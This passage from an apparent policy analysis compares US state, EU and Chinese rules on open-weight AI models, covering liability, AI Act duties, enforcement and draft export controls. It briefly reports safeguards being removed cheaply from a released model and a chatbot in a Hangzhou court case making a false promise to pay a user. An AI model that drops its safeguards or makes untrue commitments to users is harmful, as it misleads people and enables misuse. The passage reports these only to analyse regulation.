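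The state laws would barely affect this case. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Cyberattacks count only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. This attack caused too little damage, and people directed it. The developer would not have to report it. It would face a fine, payable to the state, only if it had broken its own plan or another disclosure duty.

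SB 1047 would have come closer to covering the attack. But its $500 million threshold was due to rise with inflation from 2026, so an attack causing exactly $500 million in damage today would fall just short, unless a court accepted it under a clause for harms of comparable severity. Even then, the Attorney General would have had to prove that the developer had failed to take reasonable care and was responsible for the $5,000 version.

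### A safe harbour for developers

In Illinois, OpenAI backed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), a bill that would have reduced liability further. It would have shielded frontier developers from liability for the worst harms unless they had caused them intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, a developer would have had to publish a safety protocol, follow it and publish a report on its tests. The bill covered both open and closed models. However, only developers that deployed a model themselves would have had to describe how they would monitor it, so a company that only published weights could arguably skip that part.

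Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic supported a different bill, SB 3261, that included public safety plans, incident reports and liability for serious harm to children. Experts told the magazine that the shield was unlikely to pass and set a very low bar. That summer Illinois enacted SB 315 instead.

The best argument for a liability shield is that open developers cannot see or stop what strangers do with their models. A company that fears unlimited claims may keep its weights private, and users may then turn to Chinese models whose developers American courts can hardly reach. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, from the think tank CSIS, raised a related concern. It argued that open models could give the American military more suppliers and make it less dependent on any one of them, and that officials should weigh this before limiting the models' distribution.

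The opposing argument is that liability is the only check left after release, and that the prospect of a lawsuit affects the developer's decision before the upload. If victims of the $500 million attack had a one in ten chance of winning full compensation, the developer would expect the attack to cost it $50 million. That is too little to make the developer as careful as the harm warrants, but far more than the $1 million that SB 53 could impose for a violation. A shield would therefore remove most of the developer's financial incentive to be careful.

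SB 3444 would also have protected developers in the wrong cases. Its protection covered only harms involving at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage. The company in the example could still have been sued over $500 million of damage, but a developer that had not been reckless would have been immune even if its model had helped someone kill thousands with a biological weapon.

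*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (October 2026), from the conservative Manhattan Institute, proposes a different trade. AI companies would get protection from antitrust law so that they could cooperate on safety and against theft. In exchange, they would regularly release capable open-weight models that had passed independent risk evaluations. The proposal would not protect them from victims' lawsuits, but it would require outside testing before release, which SB 3444 did not. A liability shield with the same condition would be easier to defend, because evaluators could stop a dangerous release, whereas a court could only award damages afterwards. It would still need a rule for models that pass the tests and then help to cause a disaster.

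## The European Union: open models under the AI Act

Unlike the laws of California, New York and Illinois, the European Union's AI Act of 2024 exempts developers of open models from some duties, but not if their models are among the most capable. The Act covers general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and applies to developers anywhere whose models reach the European market. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce them a year later and does so through its AI Office.

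### What openness excuses

The European Commission's *Article 53* gives the current text of the four basic duties. A developer must keep technical documents on how it trained and tested the model, which regulators can request, and give information to companies that build products on the model. It must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Developers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

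A developer that publishes its weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the two documentation duties and does not need a representative. According to guidelines from the European Commission (2025), these exemptions exist because open models help research and economic growth, and because publishing them already provides much of the transparency that the documents are for. The copyright policy and the training summary are still required because, as the European Commission's *Recital 104* explains, weights do not necessarily show what data the developer used or whether it respected copyright. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists separate exemptions for open-source applications and components.

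| Duty | Open model without systemic risk | Open model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documents for regulators | No | Yes |
| Inform companies that build on the model | No | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if foreign | No | Yes |
| Have a copyright policy | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of training content | Yes | Yes |
| Test the model and reduce systemic risks | No | Yes |
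| Report serious incidents | No | Yes |
| Protect the model against theft and attack | No | Yes |

The duties apply once a developer places a model on the European market. According to the guidelines, a developer does this when it first uploads the weights to a public site from which Europeans can download them, even for free. The developer, not the hosting site, is responsible for the model. A developer can avoid the duties by clearly excluding Europe, but a company that then builds the model into a European product takes them on. Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, gave no rights to people or companies based in the EU. Such a clause has legal effect, but it does not stop anyone in Europe from obtaining a copy.

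### Which licences qualify

The Commission interprets "free and open-source" strictly. Anyone must be able to obtain, use, modify and pass on the model without paying. A licence fails the test if it allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, or requires large companies to ask for separate permission. Meta's Llama licences require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for such permission, so Llama models do not qualify for the exemption, although Meta has advertised them as open source.

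A developer also loses the exemption if it charges for the model indirectly, for example by making users buy support or hand over personal data. It may still sell optional services alongside the free weights. This suits companies such as France's Mistral that give some models away and sell hosted versions.

The guidelines allow some safety measures. A developer may verify users' identities before they download a model, as long as it does not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. The licence may also forbid uses that would seriously endanger public safety. However, users must be free to pass the model on, so a verified user could legally give a copy to someone the developer never checked. A developer that wanted to release weights only to vetted researchers, as Özcan and colleagues propose for some models, would have to forbid such sharing and would therefore lose the exemption.

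### When a model poses systemic risk

The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act defines as a large-scale risk from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The harm need only be reasonably foreseeable. The Commission presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation based on its capabilities, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel.

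Training takes roughly six operations per active weight for each token (a word or part of a word). Kimi K3, a large open model, uses 104 billion weights at a time, so each token takes about 6.2 × 10¹¹ operations, and the model crosses the threshold of 10²⁵ operations after about 16 trillion tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, so K3 is probably close to the threshold or above it. Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, clearly above the threshold, but Meta has until August 2027 to comply because it released the model before the duties took effect.

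A developer can try to persuade the Commission that its model poses no systemic risk despite the computing power used to train it, but it cannot rely on safeguards it has added or plans to add. This matters for open-weight models because users can remove the safeguards. While the Commission considers the developer's arguments, the developer must meet all the duties that apply to models with systemic risk.

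Under the Act, a developer cannot escape classification by showing that people can already download an equally dangerous model. The second regulator in the K3.1 Pro example reasoned similarly, refusing to let one risky release justify the next. However, classification depends on how a model compares with the most advanced ones, so a model classified as risky today could lose that classification once more advanced models appear, even if it remains just as useful to a criminal.

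People who modify a model rarely become responsible for it. The guidelines treat them as its new developer only if they change it significantly, and suggest a threshold of a third of the computing power used for the original training. For Llama 3.1 405B this would be nearly 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. The hobbyist in the earlier example, who spent $5,000 on removing safeguards, would fall far below that. The Commission justified the threshold partly by saying that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such large modifications change the risk. This implies that the developer should foresee the effects of small, cheap modifications, including the removal of its safeguards.

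### Notification before release

The Act's precautionary reasoning is clearest in its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles. Under *Recital 112*, a developer should notify the AI Office within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. Because companies reserve computing power well ahead, they can know before training ends that a model will reach the threshold. According to the recital, early notice is especially important for planned open releases because measures to ensure compliance "may be more difficult to implement" after release.

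The legislators required developers to notify the Commission and to assess and reduce the risks, but not to wait for its approval before uploading the weights. The Commission therefore has to notice a problem and act before then. The twelve days that Moonshot left before publishing K3.1 Pro's weights would be too short for a serious investigation, but notification during training could give the Commission months.

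The Act's definition of a general-purpose model weakens this protection. It excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, argues that the duties may therefore not cover unreleased models, however dangerous they are. Release is also when the developer of an open model loses control of it. The Commission tries to fill the gap by encouraging developers to cooperate informally during training, but this works only with those who are willing.

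### What a recall could reach

Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Before that, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue in which the developer can offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. A developer that refuses the Commission's request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

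These powers are strong over closed models, because the provider can switch off access in Europe within hours. For an open model, they can end only the developer's own downloads and service, and other people keep their copies. The powers also apply to developers, not to hosts such as Hugging Face. The Digital Services Act lets authorities order websites to remove illegal content, but nobody has tested whether the weights of a recalled model would count.

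A recall would still affect law-abiding users. Hospitals, banks and software companies would probably stop using a model that the Commission had declared unsafe, and regulators could act against products that contain it. Criminals would keep their copies, so a recall after an open release would mainly take the model away from the people least likely to misuse it. The power is more useful as a threat before the upload, if the developer wants to sell in Europe. The Commission's powers cover companies wherever they have their headquarters (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). However, collecting a fine from a Chinese company with no assets in the EU would be much harder.

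### The compromise of 2023

The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, had no specific duties for general-purpose models. ChatGPT changed the debate, and in June 2023 the European Parliament voted for duties on the developers of all large general-purpose models (then usually called foundation models), explicitly including those with open-source licences. Negotiations with the member states began soon afterwards. Open Future, a think tank that favours open technology, reports in its tracker *AI Act and Open Source* that the Commission suggested a compromise in early October that resembled Open Future's own proposal.

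In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy resisted regulation of foundation models themselves. They proposed in a joint paper that developers should follow codes of conduct, at first without sanctions, and that the law should regulate uses of AI, not the underlying technology. Mistral, which was founded in Paris that April and had released its first model with open weights, lobbied for this position. Its advisers included Cédric O, a former French digital minister who held shares in the company. Germany also had its own developer, Aleph Alpha.

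In December, the negotiators agreed on two levels of duties, with an exemption for open models on the lower level. The 10²⁵ threshold for the higher level suited Mistral, since at the time it probably covered only OpenAI's GPT-4 and perhaps one or two other American models. President Macron still complained that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer invented. In February 2024, weeks after the member states had approved the text, Mistral launched its strongest model without publishing the weights and announced a partnership with Microsoft. Some members of the Parliament felt misled, because Mistral had presented itself as an independent European champion of open source.

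Mistral has since lost part of its protection. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules*, a guide from August 2025, lists Mistral Large 2 among the models above the threshold. The exemption still helps with the company's smaller models.

Commercial interest explains the French position well and the German position to some extent. It explains the Italian position less well because Italy had no developer of similar importance, although Italian companies also hoped to build on cheap European models. Regulatory culture better explains why the three governments proposed codes of conduct. Kagan would expect European officials and companies to settle such matters between themselves.

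### Who signed the Code of Practice

The final Act kept part of the three governments' idea, letting developers show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. Independent experts drafted the code after consulting about a thousand participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last is specific to models with systemic risk. Under the Commission's guidelines, companies that do not sign must show compliance in some other way and may face more requests for information.

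OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Mistral signed shortly after its chief executive joined other European business leaders in asking for a two-year pause in applying parts of the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer appeared on the Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025. Several of the most important publishers of open weights therefore did not sign the full code, although Meta's objections were not specific to open models.

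The code takes account of marginal risk where the Act does not. Signatories do not have to meet its security commitment for a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, and the commitment ends for any model whose weights they publish themselves. This is sensible, since securing weights that everybody has would be pointless. But every strong open release also reduces the protection that other companies must give their closed models, as under the Biden administration's 2025 rule on exporting weights.

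### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, writes that developers whose models pose systemic risk received additional questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told reporters there were two groups of requests. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they protect their models from theft, what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules.

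The Commission has not published a list of the companies that received requests, so it is unclear whether the makers of Chinese open models were among them. Huxiu reports that the recipients came from several regions. It is plausible that they included Chinese companies, because Cornelißen (2026) writes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the requests went mainly to companies that were not yet in informal contact with the AI Office. Virkkunen also said that the copyright requests went to developers that had not published the training summary or had ignored informal questions. Developers of open models must also publish that summary, so an open licence would not have exempted Chinese companies from these requests.

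The questions about theft and monitoring hardly apply once a developer has published its model's weights, but the developer can still explain how it tested the model and whether outsiders examined it before release.

The Commission's public statements have focused on closed American models. On 11 September a spokesman, asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. By then ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) summarises a Euronews report that the AI Office formally questioned both companies because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Legal experts disagreed about whether the Act covers the incidents. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter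 #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked for more information in November, including how many incidents had happened and whether they had affected the EU.

By early December the Commission had announced no measure against an open model, perhaps partly because the summer's best-known incidents involved closed models, whose developers could see what had gone wrong and report it. Nobody can send such a report about a downloaded copy of K3.1 Pro. Even with closed models, the Commission depends heavily on the companies for information. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, quotes Brando Benifei, who helped lead the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, complaining that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil society groups ask the EU to build its own capacity to check what developers declare. Open models would be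 a good place to start, because evaluators can download them without asking anyone.

### Who pays for harm

The AI Act imposes fines on developers but does not compensate victims. For that purpose, the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in September 2022, which would have made negligence claims easier. If a victim proved that a defendant had been careless, a court could often have presumed that the carelessness caused the AI system's output. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The proposal would not have covered cases where a person merely followed a system's advice, so it would have given little help to victims of criminals who had consulted an open model.

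In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. That same week, the American vice-president, JD Vance, attacked European technology rules at a summit in Paris, and critics suspected American pressure. Victims must now rely on the negligence law of each member state. In Germany, for example, people can sue over the breach of a statute meant to protect them, but courts have not decided whether the AI Act is such a statute.

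A new Product Liability Directive will apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A victim must prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The directive explicitly covers software, while American courts are still debating whether software counts as a product. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

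Open-source software is exempt if someone develops or supplies it outside a commercial activity. This clearly protects a volunteer or a university that publishes a model for free. It is less clear whether it protects a company like Moonshot or Mistral, which charges nothing for the weights but may publish them to attract customers to its paid service. The directive's recitals treat software as commercial if the supplier asks for money or personal data in return, with exceptions for some uses of the data, so a company that asks for neither has a good argument that it is exempt. If a manufacturer builds a free model into a commercial product, victims can sue the manufacturer. K3.1 Pro, published in November, probably falls outside the new directive in any case.

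The directive would change little in the earlier example of a $500 million attack on an electricity company. It compensates only individuals, for death, injury, and damage to property or data not used exclusively for work. A customer injured in the blackout could sue, but the electricity company could not claim for its equipment. The customer would have to show that helping criminals made the model defective. If the hobbyist's change counted as a substantial modification, he would become the manufacturer of the modified version, and the original developer could argue that its own version had not been defective. European law is stricter than American law on ordinary software accidents, but it hardly covers the misuse that makes open weights controversial.

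### Precaution and independence

On paper, the EU has been more precautionary towards open models than the US federal government, as Vogel's thesis predicts. It imposed duties first, bases them on foreseeable harm, and requires developers to show that a very large model is safe enough. Jasanoff's distinction between product and process also mostly fits, since the computing threshold and the open-source exemption both depend on how a developer made or released the model. The Commission's power to designate a smaller model because of its capabilities is closer to a product rule.

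In practice the EU has restricted no model, while the US government barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. The EU also gave most open developers an exemption, dropped its AI liability proposal and postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses until 2027 and 2028. Unlike in the GM crops dispute, Europe wants more of this technology, provided that it does not depend on foreigners for it.

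Independence is a strong reason to favour open models, since no foreign government can cut off access to them as Washington did with Anthropic's. CFG's *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, a submission from a Brussels think tank, accepts this argument but points out that the leading open models are Chinese, so adopting them uncritically replaces one dependency with another. The two dependencies differ because nobody in Beijing can switch off a copy that a European hospital already has. But Chinese companies could stop publishing new models, and users might not notice flaws or bias in the current ones.

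CFG estimates that the EU has 5–6% of the world's AI computing power, compared with about 75% for the United States, and that Mistral trails the leading American and Chinese developers by six to twelve months. It wants governments to direct some of the roughly €2 trillion they spend each year on public procurement towards European open developers, and to make openness depend on demonstrated safety. It also warns against requiring open models where closed ones are much better. The safety condition would be stricter than the AI Act, which does not require proof of safety before release.

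Europe's market position gives the Commission a reason to be cautious about enforcement. The Commission can easily enforce the rules against Mistral, which is based in Paris, has signed the code and sells to European governments, but it has far less power over Moonshot or DeepSeek. If it became much stricter about open weights, the company Europe relies on for an alternative would be affected first, while Chinese weights would still be available to download.

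## China: from encouraging open release to drafting export controls

European regulators have little influence over the Chinese companies that publish the best open models, such as Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. The Chinese government could order these companies to keep a model private, but so far it has encouraged them to publish. In October 2026, however, two ministries proposed adding the most powerful models to China's list of controlled technology exports, while promising almost immediate permission for companies that release them openly.

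### Why Chinese companies publish their weights

Since October 2022, US rules have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. A developer short of chips has to divide them between training its next model and answering customers' requests. If it publishes the weights, other companies can answer some of those requests on their own hardware. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, the China scholar Graham Webster (2026) counts this among the reasons for open release.

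Open weights also attract foreign customers who do not want to send data to servers in China. *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026), an article in the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily, gives the example of SEA-LION v4, a Singaporean model for Southeast Asian languages built on Alibaba's open model Qwen, which covers 119 languages. Webster suggests that people who build on Qwen may later buy more from Chinese cloud companies.

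Developers can still earn money from a model they publish, and People's Daily lists hosted access, fine-tuning and platforms for AI agents as ways to do so. Few customers can run a model as large as Kimi K3, so most will pay a company to host it. That company may be a rival cloud provider, which gives developers a reason to offer a model through their own apps first, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro.

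Releasing models openly can improve a company's reputation with potential staff and investors. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that open release was more a cultural act than a commercial one and that it made a company attractive to work for. Webster thinks other startups learned this from the attention DeepSeek received in 2025. A widely used open model is also good publicity for a share sale. Moonshot plans to list its shares in Hong Kong in early 2027, according to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in the magazine South Reviews (Rong, 2026).

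### What the state contributed

The government supported open technology before large language models existed. Its 2017 AI plan made "open source and openness" a basic principle, although Webster points out that the phrase then referred to sharing software and research in general. In an August 2025 directive, the State Council promised to support open-source AI communities and encouraged universities to give students credit for contributing to them. Several cities also subsidise computing power for AI companies.

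This support does not explain which companies publish, because companies made different commercial choices under the same official policy. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, which paid for its research, and it had been publishing models for more than a year when Premier Li Qiang invited Liang to a meeting in January 2025. Baidu's founder argued for closed models in 2024, but the company published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in 2025, after DeepSeek's success. It kept the later Ernie 5.0 closed. Alibaba published many Qwen models in 2025 but kept its largest, Qwen3-Max, closed.

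The state's more important contribution has been to allow open releases. Webster argues that Beijing could certainly stop a Chinese company from releasing weights, by legal or other means. He therefore concludes that officials did not consider the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk.

The state also publicises the results. Within days of K3's release, the science ministry's newspaper, Science and Technology Daily, celebrated it as the largest open model in the world (*国产开源大模型参数规模冲击新高度*, 2026). Three months later, the ministry co-signed a proposal to control models of that size.

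### Development and security

President Xi Jinping spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot published K3. He called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Some observers concluded that China had committed itself to open weights, but Webster disagrees. The line came from the first of four "views" on AI, and in the second Xi called for awareness of risk and for secure and controllable AI. Near the end he also asked for better measures against loss of control.

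The pairing of development and security is much older than the speech. In 2014 Xi described development as the foundation of security and security as a precondition of development. China's 2023 rules on generative AI commit the state to giving both equal weight. The Chinese word *anquan* means both security and safety, so a statement about it can concern foreign hackers, political stability or an AI system that escapes human control. The doctrine is a poor guide to what the government will do, because it does not specify which goal takes priority when they conflict and an official could cite it in favour of almost any decision about open models.

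Under the 2023 rules, control begins when a company offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. The company is responsible for what its model produces and must keep it in line with "core socialist values". If the service could influence public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Under a technical standard, a model should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. The rules do not cover companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the mainland public. The April 2023 draft did not contain this exclusion.

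DeepSeek's app in China falls under strict censorship rules, but these rules hardly affect the company's decision to upload its models' weights. Webster thinks officials can tolerate the release of weights because a model is of little use to dissidents who have no audience. People in China have to verify their identity to get online and to use the large platforms, so the authorities could probably trace anyone who used a model to organise protests. Running the best open models also requires hardware that can cost millions of dollars.

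Some censorship remains in the released weights, as American testers found with DeepSeek's models, but it can sometimes be removed. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on subjects censored in China. But the Chinese authorities block Hugging Face, even though Chinese companies use it to reach foreign users.

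### Announcement No. 48

Chinese law bans the export of some technologies, requires a licence for others and lets companies export the rest freely. The government has used these controls as a bargaining tool before. In August 2020, while the Trump administration was pressing for a sale of TikTok's American business, it began requiring a licence to export recommendation algorithms, which gave Beijing a say in the deal.

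On 16 October 2026, in the commerce ministry's Announcement No. 48 (2026), the ministries of commerce and science proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. Of these, 23 are in AI and the others are in biomedicine and solar power. The draft would prohibit exports of 14 of the technologies and restrict exports of the other 26, according to the commerce ministry's answers to questions, printed in CCTV News's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). The ministry said the changes were routine and did not target any country.

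Rong describes the AI entries in detail, and Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) confirms several of them.

| | Prohibited | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | AI that generates and mutates malicious code | AI that helps to find software vulnerabilities |
| Training data | Models that use China's "core data" in training | Models that use "important data" in training |
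| Size and ability | None | Large models that meet any one of three tests |
| Agents | High-performing agents for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Agents above certain performance levels |
| Hardware | None | Designs for advanced AI chips; technology for clusters of 10,000 or more accelerator chips |

China's Data Security Law defines core data as data that concerns national security, vital parts of the economy or major public interests. Important data is the next category down. An agent would meet the required performance level if, for example, it could split a task into at least 20 steps with 80% accuracy and complete 90% of those steps.

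A model counts as large if its training run used at least 10²⁶ operations, if it has at least two trillion parameters, or if it ranks among the ten most capable models in the world. The compute threshold matches California's and is ten times the European one. The parameter test looks cruder because it counts every weight in the model. K3 uses only a small fraction of its weights for any one piece of text, so a smaller model that used all its weights might need more computation to run. The ranking depends on which leaderboard officials use, and a model can drop out of the top ten just because others improve. None of the three tests measures how dangerous a model is, although the separate entries on hacking address one particular danger.

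### Access and possession

A Chinese company can make a model available abroad in several ways. According to the ministry's answers, how it would treat each one depends on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country.

| What the company does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use it through an API, website, app or software subscription | Outside the controls |
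| Puts a lightweight version on users' own devices | Outside the controls |
| Runs it on the company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence |
| Installs it on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |
| Publishes it openly for the first time | Automatic licence |
| Shares technology that is already public | Outside the controls |

Under China's rules on technology exports, the ministries have up to 30 working days to review an application for an ordinary licence and another 15 to approve the signed contract. With an automatic licence, the ministry said, companies could "basically" export as soon as they had filed.

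The result looks odd from the standpoint of misuse, because a company would need an ordinary licence to install a restricted model at one foreign bank but could give the same model to everyone in the world almost at once. The case of Manus, a maker of AI agents, helps explain this. Manus moved its headquarters and key staff from China to Singapore in summer 2025, and in December Meta announced that it would buy the company for at least $2 billion. Chinese officials investigated, banned the purchase in April 2026 and told the parties to undo it. In August Manus said it would remain independent. Rong sees the case as an important cause of the new controls. Publishing a model gives foreigners a copy of one product, but selling a company can also give them the patents, the unpublished code and the people who would build the next version.

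The draft is also nearly the opposite of what Washington did in June 2026, when it barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models that stayed on the company's own servers. The Chinese ministry would control possession of models but not this kind of remote use.

### Whether a first open release needs a licence

The announcement exempts technology that has entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. Read alone, the exemption leaves open the same question as the Dutch flu case. A developer could argue that its model becomes public the moment it uploads the weights, so no open release ever needs permission.

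The ministry's answers contradict that reading. They list open-sourcing AI technology among the exports that would receive an automatic licence, separately from technology that is already public. If the final rules follow them, a company would have to file before it first published a restricted model, and the exemption would then cover later copies. Like the Dutch court, the ministry would treat publication as an export, but permission would be almost guaranteed. The word "basically" leaves officials some room to refuse a licence, and they have not explained when they would.

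Automatic licences probably would not help with prohibited technology, which companies cannot export at all. The uncertainty about hacking therefore matters more than the uncertainty about size. The draft prohibits AI that generates malicious code. K3.1 Pro is a general model, but it wrote working attacks in most of the tasks in Moonshot's own test. If officials decided that such a model fell under the prohibition, its developer could not legally publish it. Officials may, however, intend the prohibition to cover only specialised hacking tools, which would leave most open models unaffected.

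Until the final list takes effect, companies must register before exporting any of the 40 technologies. This covers transferring ownership abroad, licensing Chinese technology for use abroad, and giving a foreigner control of the technology's owner. The ministry can add other cases by notice. Companies decide for themselves whether their technology is covered, and they must also register exports already under way. The announcement does not require them to wait for approval.

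An open licence allows people abroad to use Chinese technology, so an open release seems to belong to the second case. Official practice supports this. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that, on 22 October, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV said DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed registration for open release and for licensing models overseas. The account added that companies could carry on selling abroad "as usual" (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). However, the registration form fits an open release badly, because it has fields for the recipient, the destination country and the expected price, and a free upload has no particular recipient or destination.

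### Kimi K3, K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4-Pro

K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, easily meets the parameter test, and meeting one test is enough. It was probably also among the ten best models when it came out. It probably does not meet the compute test. At about 6.2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, Moonshot would have needed some 160 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations, roughly ten times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, although later stages of training add to the total. The controls would not apply to K3's weights, however, because Moonshot had already published them three months before the draft.

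DeepSeek V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, which is below the threshold, but Rong places it in the global top ten, so it would be restricted if DeepSeek had kept it private. However, anyone can download its weights under the permissive MIT licence, and Rong concludes that the new rules will not affect it in practice.

Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 would be subject to the draft controls. Rong reports that it has more than two trillion parameters, and because it is closed, the exemption for open models would not apply. Baidu could still sell access to it abroad, but would need a licence to install it on a foreign customer's servers. The draft would therefore make closed models slightly less convenient to export than open ones.

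K3.1 Pro is the hardest case. Moonshot AI describes it as a model of the three-trillion-parameter class, so it exceeds the threshold. Its weights were new, though it was developed from K3, and Moonshot put them on Hugging Face nineteen days after the interim rule began, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). It is unclear whether Moonshot registered before the release. Under the final rules, the model would presumably need an automatic licence, and each later version would need another.

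A week after the announcement, Constantin reported that Moonshot had removed hacking material from the model's training data, a decision that fits the government's concerns. Moonshot must have chosen the data before the ministry published the draft, so it was probably not responding to the draft itself. But the ministry had consulted leading companies before announcing the proposal, so Moonshot may have known what was coming.

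### Liability for generative software

The export controls affect what leaves China, while people harmed by a model inside China have to rely on the courts. In 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on AI cases, summarised in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026). For generative AI that exists only as software, a victim must show that the provider was at fault. The court's official commentary adds that the duty of care of developers and providers grows, compared with that of users, as a system acts more independently. The standard is stricter for AI in physical form, such as robots.

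A case from Hangzhou illustrates the approach. A chatbot gave a user wrong information about a university and told him it would pay him 100,000 yuan if it had made a mistake. He sued its provider. The court treated the chatbot as a service, not a product, so he had to prove fault, and he lost. The judges also held that the chatbot's promise did not bind the company.

The fault standard makes it hard to hold a developer responsible for harm done with its open weights. If criminals used a downloaded model to shut down a Chinese electricity company, the company would have to show that the developer had been careless, for example by ignoring its own test results. China's Civil Code also says that a third party who causes harm should bear the liability, which suggests that the criminals would be liable. A developer that only publishes weights does not run the service, so it is unclear how much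 of a provider's duty would apply to it. The opinion might matter more for open agents, because the duty of care rises with autonomy, but the developer cannot control what a user lets an agent do.

In China, as in Europe and the United States, a company that publishes model weights is likely to face the strongest legal pressure from officials, before it uploads them.

### An unresolved balance or a closing door

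Webster wrote in August, before the draft, that Beijing had embraced open models without deciding how to balance them against security. He considered cyberattacks on Chinese interests the most plausible reason for a future clampdown. By then, the American and British governments had rated recent Chinese models as significantly behind in hacking ability, which helped explain why Chinese officials had not acted.

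That explanation has since weakened. By AISI's measure, K3.1 Pro has caught up with Claude Mythos 5, and the Chinese government still did not stop Moonshot from publishing it. Officials may accept the risk. They may also reason that people attacking China can already use American models of similar strength, or they may not have finished writing the rules.

Other evidence suggests that the government is preparing to restrict China's best models. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a July Reuters report that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The October draft is milder because it does not restrict online access, but it covers the strongest models, and registration became compulsory the day the draft was published.

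The columnist Catherine Thorbecke takes a middle position in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), arguing that Beijing is not cutting off the supply now but is making clear that it can. Her reading fits the text of the draft best. At present a Chinese company can publish a model unless it is told not to. Under the draft it would need a licence, which officials would normally grant at once. Officials could later end the automatic licence for open releases and apply the ordinary procedure, without writing a new control.

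The favourable treatment still seems sincere. People's Daily praised K3.1 Pro's release on 21 November, six days after the comment period closed. Citing industry ministry data, it reported that Chinese open models had passed ten billion downloads, and it argued that such models give developing countries cheap access to advanced AI. The commerce ministry has also promised easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China initiated. Wanting this influence gives the government a good reason to keep allowing open releases.

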